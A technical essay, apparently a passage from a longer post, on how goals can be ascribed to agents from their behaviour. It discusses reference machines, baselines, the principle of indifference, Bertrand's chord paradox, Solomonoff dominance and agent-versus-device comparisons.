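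Another commenter found a counterexample to the first repair. Suppose an agent sees a green or a red light at every step, and let k be the number of greens before the first red. The utility functions U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k) both assign 1 to endless green. If pressing left is the best way to keep the light green, always pressing left is optimal for both. Near the history of endless green, α would have to equal (3/2)^k for every large k at once, which is impossible.

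The difference between these goals could change what an AI acting on them chooses. Suppose it can have either one green for certain or a 60 per cent chance of three greens and a 40 per cent chance of none. It would take the gamble under U₁, where the gamble has an expected value of 0.525 and the certain green has a value of 0.5. It would decline the gamble under U₂, where the values are 0.578 and 0.667.

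The commenter's example does not settle the case Kosoy cares about, because "always press left" is a simple policy and so has low agency. The commenter suspected that the problem persists for infinitely agentic policies but could not construct an example. The example also relies on a machine specially built to guarantee that pressing left is optimal. The machine's prior gives three quarters of its weight to an environment where the action determines the light.

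When several goals fit a policy equally well, the choice between them depends on their description lengths, which depend on the reference machine. So the choice of reference machine may determine which goal is ascribed, even to an ideal agent with known beliefs.

### Looking for a natural machine

Ray Solomonoff's definition of a universal machine is stricter than Kolmogorov's, but it doesn't rule out any more rankings of goals. Kolmogorov required only that description lengths on the chosen machine exceed those on any other by at most a constant. Solomonoff required that the machine can run any other machine's programs after a fixed prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, another machine meets Solomonoff's and gives exactly the same description lengths. Solomonoff's condition even allows one machine on which all lengths are even numbers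 and another on which they are all odd.

Hutter proposed accepting only machines that have a short translator on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine, and they use their threatening prior to show that a machine with a short translator can still produce a bad prior.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all of them. He expected unnatural machines to be hard to imitate. The machine with the one-bit string can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate it. His method starts with any universal machine and feeds it random bits. After each bit, the machine treats the remaining input as some machine would from the start, and the walk moves to that machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, each is chosen with equal probability,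 and if only one does, the walk follows that one. A long walk should visit natural machines often and contrived ones rarely. If the share of time spent at each machine approached a fixed value, these shares could serve as weights.

They do not settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th turns into the next with a probability of 1 − 2^(−i). The probability of following the chain for ever is

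½ · ¾ · ⅞ · … ≈ 0.29,

so the walk can wander off and never return. He compares the chain to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does converge for some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, a certain bit string resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine, which keeps the walk from escaping. But somebody has to choose the string and the machine, and different choices give different weights.

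Müller argues that every other attempt will also leave some arbitrariness, because we can rename a machine's outputs. If we swap two outputs of any machine, say the encodings of "number of lamps" and of the copy goal, the new machine gives each goal the other's description length. If we do the same to every machine in a set, they imitate one another exactly as before, so we cannot use a rule based on imitation to choose the original set over the renamed one.

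We might want to exclude complicated renamings, since a simple renaming has a short translator and can change the scores only a little. But we again need a machine to measure how complicated each renaming is.

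## Arguments for a privileged baseline

Müller's attempt to find a natural reference machine failed, but there might still be a natural baseline. The most familiar argument for one starts from the *principle of indifference*, under which we should give two cases the same probability if we have no reason to expect one more than the other. We don't know what an agent without goals would do, so we should treat all its actions as equally likely, which makes the baseline uniform.

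*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) derives the principle of indifference from a symmetry. If we know nothing about which of n cases holds, swapping the names of two cases doesn't change what we know, so the two must have the same probability. Since this is true of every pair, each case has probability 1/n.

The principle of indifference gives each of n cases a probability of 1/n, but n depends on how we list the cases. Norton repeats an example from John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle. In it, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The probability that he comes from France is 1/3 if we list the three places separately, but 1/2 if we list Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles.

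### Random chords

In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that continuous quantities cause the same trouble. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inside that circle. A chord is long enough if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. Bertrand found three answers:

- 1/3, if we pick one end of the chord and then choose its direction uniformly
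- 1/2, if we choose the midpoint's distance from the centre uniformly
- 1/4, if we choose the midpoint uniformly from the area of the circle

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, replied that only 1/2 is right. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that we should be indifferent between whole *problems* instead of between cases. Bertrand's question doesn't give the size or position of the circle, so if it has an answer, the answer can't depend on them. Jaynes pictured long straws falling on a floor. For the distribution to look the same on circles of every size, the probability that a midpoint lies within distance r of the centre of a circle of radius R must be

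(r/R)^q

for some positive constant q. The answer to Bertrand's question is then 2^(−q). A straw that crosses one circle usually also crosses a slightly shifted one, and the distribution looks the same on both only if q = 1. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chords from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. He argued that a thrower would need great skill to produce anything else, because any other distribution would have to differ from one circle to the next.

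However, Drory (2015) shows in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the same symmetries also support Bertrand's other answers. Suppose we throw darts and let each dart mark the midpoint of a chord. If the circle shifts, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas with straws the chord's line stays and the midpoint changes. Symmetry under shifts now requires q = 2, and the answer is 1/4. Spinning a needle once to choose a point on the circle and again to choose a direction gives 1/3. Drory tested a version of this last procedure by standing a stick on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. In 700 drops, the stick landed across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9 per cent) were long enough.

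Symmetry therefore gives an answer only once someone has chosen a procedure. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) interprets indifference as requiring only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with this requirement.

### What symmetry settles about actions

Jaynes's method helps with some baselines. For the cyclist riding at 30 kilometres an hour, the choice between "go slowly" and "go fast" depended on whether speed, its logarithm or the time per kilometre was uniform. If changing the unit of measurement should make no difference, the logarithm of speed must be uniform. The logarithm of the time per kilometre is then uniform too, so the baseline is the same whether we measure speed or time per kilometre.

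Norton objects that two people who measure in minutes and seconds are not in the same position, since both know which unit is longer. A more practical difficulty is that a uniform distribution over the logarithms of all positive speeds can't add up to one, so someone has to set limits on the speeds. With limits of 1 and 100 kilometres an hour, "go fast" has 1.94 agency bits and "go slowly" has 0.44. With limits of 10 and 100, "go fast" has 0.94 and "go slowly" has 1.07, so the ascribed goal changes to "go slowly".

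Symmetry determines even less for a list of actions. Swapping the names "left" and "right" is a relabelling, so the two probabilities must be equal. Splitting "right" into two kinds of step is not a relabelling, because the new list is longer. If splitting also had to make no difference, the probability of "left" would have to be both 1/2 and 1/3. Jaynes suspected a similar problem in a puzzle he left unsolved, about the unknown proportion of wine in a mixture with water. He thought the puzzle might leave so much unspecified that no distribution could respect all its symmetries.

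Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random distribution that fits what we know. When we know nothing, that is the uniform distribution over whichever actions we have listed, so this principle presupposes the list too. MacDermott and colleagues use it to model how an agent with a given goal behaves. They subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess for a simpler reason, to measure accuracy relative to chance, but chance accuracy also depends on the list.

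Norton concludes that complete ignorance gives the same degree of belief to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible, so it isn't a probability distribution. This may well be right about ignorance, but ignorance of this kind would be useless as a baseline. The claim that a random policy does at least as well as the agent would get the same degree of belief for nearly every goal, and the shortest of those goals would be ascribed to the agent regardless of its behaviour.

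### The most cautious baseline

The program baseline has a better claim to be special, because it includes every other computable baseline as a possibility. Let μ be a computable baseline, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that turns coin flips into policies drawn from μ. As in the bound on agency by chance, a random tape begins with this program with a probability of about 2^(−K(μ)). So at least when the number of steps is finite, the program baseline ξ satisfies, for every set S of policies,

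ξ(S) ≥ 2^(−K(μ) − c) · μ(S),

where c covers details of the encoding. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the corresponding theorem for Solomonoff's prior, and the property is called *dominance*. If S is the set of policies that serve a goal at least as well as the agent does, taking minus log₂ of both sides gives

agency bits under ξ ≤ agency bits under μ + K(μ) + c.

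In the toy language for thirty lamps, a 1 followed by thirty random bits sets each lamp by a coin flip. Half of all random programs begin with 1, so a goal can have at most one more bit under the random-program baseline than under the uniform baseline. It can also have far fewer, as with "number of lamps", which dropped from 30 bits to 2.

The program baseline is therefore the most cautious choice, up to the description length of the baseline it is compared with. If it assigns a goal 1,000 agency bits, a baseline μ with a 50-bit description assigns that goal at least about 950. Someone who worries about calling things purposeful too easily has a reason to prefer the program baseline.

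The guarantee is weaker when K(μ) is larger. Describing a baseline that adds noise to the weights of Pythia 31M requires specifying those weights, which take about half a billion bits, so the guarantee is practically useless for that baseline. The constant also depends on the reference machine and, as Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), two machines can differ by any amount on a given sequence if we choose the machines after seeing the sequence.

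Dominance also gives no special reason to favor short programs, because any weighted mixture dominates its members. If μ has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives a goal at most log₂(1/w) more agency bits than μ does, however the weights were chosen. Sterkenburg uses the same inequality to show that a mixture of predictors never does much worse than any predictor in it, and he doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to the explanation. Solomonoff's priors are exactly the mixtures formed by giving any computable weights to a suitable list of all approximable distributions. So the argument from dominance supports a whole class of baselines, which can give different results for the same agent.

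No baseline that dominates all the others can be computed, either. Sterkenburg presents an argument about predictors by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which also applies to baselines. Suppose a computable baseline did dominate all the others. For an agent with two actions and no observations, a program could take whichever action the baseline makes less likely at each step. After T steps, this behaviour has a probability of at most 2^(−T) under the baseline, so its copy goal has at least T agency bits. But another computable baseline, which has a short description, returns this policy every time and gives the copy goal 0 bits. The gap grows with T and eventually exceeds any constant, so the first baseline doesn't dominate the second.

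Charging for running time makes the program baseline computable to any accuracy but weakens the guarantee. If drawing and running a policy from μ takes up to t steps, and each doubling of the time costs λ bits, then

agency bits under ξ ≤ agency bits under μ + K(μ) + λ · log₂ t + c.

With λ = 1, a million steps add 20 bits. The weight λ is again a free choice, and its value determined whether the agent at the safe was ascribed the goal of solving the puzzle.

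Perhaps the more serious objection is that low agency bits are a reason for caution about whether an agent has a goal, but don't help identify which goal it has. The ranking depends on differences between the goals' scores, and in simple environments the program baseline makes those scores nearly equal. This caution is of little use to an AI that has to act on the highest-scoring goal.

### Where the behaviour came from

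Another approach, suggested by Drory's straws and darts, is to find out what procedure is at work. A *causal baseline* is the process that would have produced the agent's behaviour if nothing had selected it for the goal. This could be the random draw of starting weights for a trained neural network, or random mutation for an animal. Norton notes that with dice and darts, physical symmetry is a more reliable guide to probabilities than our ignorance is, and a causal baseline likewise relies on physical facts.

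Agency bits then indicate how hard a policy would be to find by trial and error. If a designer draws n policies from the baseline and keeps the one that serves the goal best, the chance that any of them reaches m agency bits is at most n · 2^(−m), so reaching m bits takes about 2^m draws. More than 3 per cent of random networks without a hidden layer could balance the pole in CartPole, so keeping the best of a few dozen would usually be enough. Reaching 100 agency bits would take about 10³⁰ draws, so we can be sure that such a policy was not found just by picking the best of a modest number of random draws.

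The drawback is that the policy alone no longer determines the score. Two networks with identical weights can have different histories, one trained from scratch and the other adjusted slightly from a model that was already good at the task. The same behaviour then has many agency bits in the first case and few in the second. That is reasonable for measuring what the latest round of training achieved, but odd for measuring what the network is trying to do now.

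For people, somebody would have to decide how far back to start randomizing. Suppose half of all single mutations leave a person as good at finding food as before. If the baseline is a random single mutation of that person's genes, the goal of eating has only 1 agency bit, even though evolution selected for it over hundreds of millions of years. If the baseline is completely random genes, almost none would produce a living thing, so the goal would have a huge number of bits. Starting from a newborn brain and a random upbringing would give another number.

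It's also hard to remove selection for one goal and keep the rest of the process. A factory that tests thermostats for steady temperatures also selects for low heating bills. If we remove the test, we remove selection for both.

Whether to count an agent's origin also matters for other definitions of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An existing thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

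### Agents and devices

Systems without goals, such as a jammed heater or a falling stone, need not behave randomly. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation directly states how the system responds to each input, while an *agent* explanation derives the system's behaviour from a goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we should treat something as having beliefs and desires when this is a good way to predict its behaviour.

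A stone's path is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical description and its goal description are about equally long. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but saying that it wants to win at Go is much shorter than listing its weights.

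Orseau and colleagues average over many devices to get the probability M_d that a device would behave as observed, and over many goals to get the corresponding probability M_g for an agent. They give the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability, so Bayes's rule yields

Pr[agent | behaviour] = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This uses the probability of exactly what happened, so the objection about p-values doesn't apply.

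The method was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 such situations and four moves, there are about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules, and the model also allows for random deviations. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The figures below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability each explanation gives the observed moves, so lower figures mean a better fit.

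| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still counts as an agent because reactions to walls don't easily explain even an inefficient route to a distant balloon. The figure for switching balloons comes from a model that lets agents change goals. If agents can't change goals, the agent explanation gets 92.1, and the same behaviour counts as that of a device. The list of possible goals contained only the four balloons. The wall-follower might count as an agent if the list also included "avoid walls".

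A uniform baseline, which gives each of the four moves equal probability, would give the 66-step detour a figure of 66 · ln 4 = 91.5. The agent explanation beats this baseline by 19.5 nats (28 bits), but beats the device explanation by only 11.5 nats (17 bits). Simple reactions account for the other 11 bits. For the 100 random moves, the uniform baseline gives 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The method has no separate category for chance, so it assigns a 92 per cent probability to the random triangle being a device.

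Comparing agents with devices doesn't remove the earlier difficulties. If the devices are all programs, weighted by length, they include a program that takes a goal and works out how to pursue it. An agent explanation can then beat the best device explanation by at most the length of this program, so the two nearly tie, much as they do under the program baseline. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time. But the agent explanation has no such penalty for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by counting the description length of each goal twice. This might work, but the factor of two doesn't follow from the theory.

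They don't regard their probability as a fact about the system alone. It also depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### How often chance looks like a goal

The probability in the goal score is a p-value, the chance that the baseline alone would produce a result at least this good. Statisticians distrust p-values when someone picks the hypothesis after seeing the data, which is how the method picks its goal. In *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, Gurevich and Passmore (2011) ask when it is acceptable to pick a hypothesis this way. Their answer resembles Yudkowsky's rule for the thirty coin flips. An improbable event counts against chance if its description is so short that someone could naturally have written it down beforehand. There must be few such events, because with enough of them, one is likely to happen by chance.

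One of their examples is a real county clerk in New Jersey, Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat who drew lots for the top line of the ballot. Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. Fair draws would give them the top line at least 40 times with probability 42/2⁴¹, which is equivalent to 35.6 bits. If the goal "put the Democrats first" takes 15 bits to describe, it scores 35.6 − 15 = 20.6 bits.

Subtracting the description length is exactly the correction that this kind of test needs. To see why, fix a goal U and let q(π) be the share of baseline policies that serve U at least as well as π does. If we draw π from the baseline, the probability that q(π) is at most x is itself at most x, since the policies in question all lie in the top share x of the ranking. The goal scores m or more only if q(π) ≤ 2^(−m − K(U)). The probability that *some* goal scores m or more is at most the sum of these probabilities,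 so

Pr[some goal scores ≥ m] ≤ Σ_U 2^(−m − K(U)) ≤ 2^(−m).

The last step uses the Kraft inequality, by which the terms 2^(−K(U)) sum to at most one. Fair draws would therefore give some goal a score of 20.6 or more at most once in 1.6 million cases. This is strong evidence against fair draws, but it doesn't show what happened instead, since faulty equipment could have the same effect as intent. The court suggested changes to the procedure, and Caputo was not punished.

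Data compression has the same guarantee. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that the chance of compressing fair coin flips by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, whichever code we use. *Using Data Compressors to Construct Rank Tests* (2007) proves that a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution keeps its false alarm rate within the stated limit with any code, though a poor code makes the test less likely to detect a difference.

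Likewise, the bound on the goal score holds for every baseline and every reference machine, as long as we fix them before looking at the behaviour. When the robot lights all thirty lamps, "number of lamps" scores 26 under a uniform baseline, but only 0.56 under a baseline for a household that leaves each lamp on nine times in ten. Both scores are correct, because lighting all thirty lamps by fair coin flips would be extraordinary, while finding them all lit in that household is unremarkable. A high score guards against mistaking a lucky result under the baseline for a goal, but it doesn't show which baseline to use, or even that the agent has a goal. The heater that jammed for a year scores over half a million bits under a uniform baseline, which shows only that its behaviour wasn't uniformly random.

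Using several baselines at once makes the test stronger. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) looks for patterns that occur in a network more often than chance would explain. There are many ways to define a random network, so the method calculates a limit on how well any model in a chosen set could compress the data. If the pattern allows better compression than this limit, we can reject every model in the set.

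### Agency relative to a frame

Some researchers think we should stop looking for a privileged baseline. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the system itself doesn't determine. They discuss four:

- A boundary between the agent and its surroundings. A person's stick may belong on either side, depending on what the person is doing with it.
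- A set of causal variables that determines whether the system is the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is presumably not.
- A standard for which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- A standard for what counts as adapting. A fixed policy responds to its inputs, but it always responds to the same input in the same way.

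The goal score requires similar commitments, including a list of actions, a baseline and a reference machine. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and do not settle how to choose a frame. They suggest the best frame may be the one that predicts or explains the most, which is close to Dennett's view.

A judgement that depends on a frame of reference isn't necessarily arbitrary. Passengers on different trains disagree about how fast two cars are going, but agree about which car is overtaking the other. Similarly, we could ascribe a goal to an agent only if that goal ranks first under every reasonable baseline.

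Some baselines must be excluded as unreasonable. For example, one baseline always returns the agent's own policy, and under it no goal has any agency bits. A natural limit is to admit only baselines with descriptions of at most k bits. We can then use dominance to check all of them at once, because a goal has at most k + c fewer agency bits under any such baseline than under the program baseline. For a safe with a patternless 60-digit code, "open the safe" has about 190 agency bits under the program baseline, so it beats the constant goal under every computable baseline with a description much shorter than 190 bits. A baseline of people who already know the code would reverse this ranking, but its description has to contain the code, which takes 199 bits.

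This works because the constant goal has no agency bits under any baseline. It doesn't work for choosing between two real goals, because dominance limits how many bits one goal can lose but not how many the other can gain. The copy goal scores about zero under the program baseline, but it can lead by thousands of bits under a uniform baseline, even though the uniform baseline has a very short description. Agreement can therefore show that an agent is pursuing some goal more easily than it can identify the goal.

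To compare two real goals, we have to check each baseline separately. For the ten-step thermostat, "every step" had more agency bits than "first step" when we drew single runs or complete policies, and the same number when we drew policies without memory. If both descriptions are equally long, "every step" scores at least as high as "first step" under all three baselines. If the description of "every step" is even one bit longer, "first step" scores higher when we draw policies without memory, so the baselines no longer agree. For the driver on the direct road, we ascribed the goal of taking that road if routes were equally likely, and no goal if turns were. Both baselines seem reasonable, so this rule ascribes no goal to the driver, which may be right after one trip past one junction.
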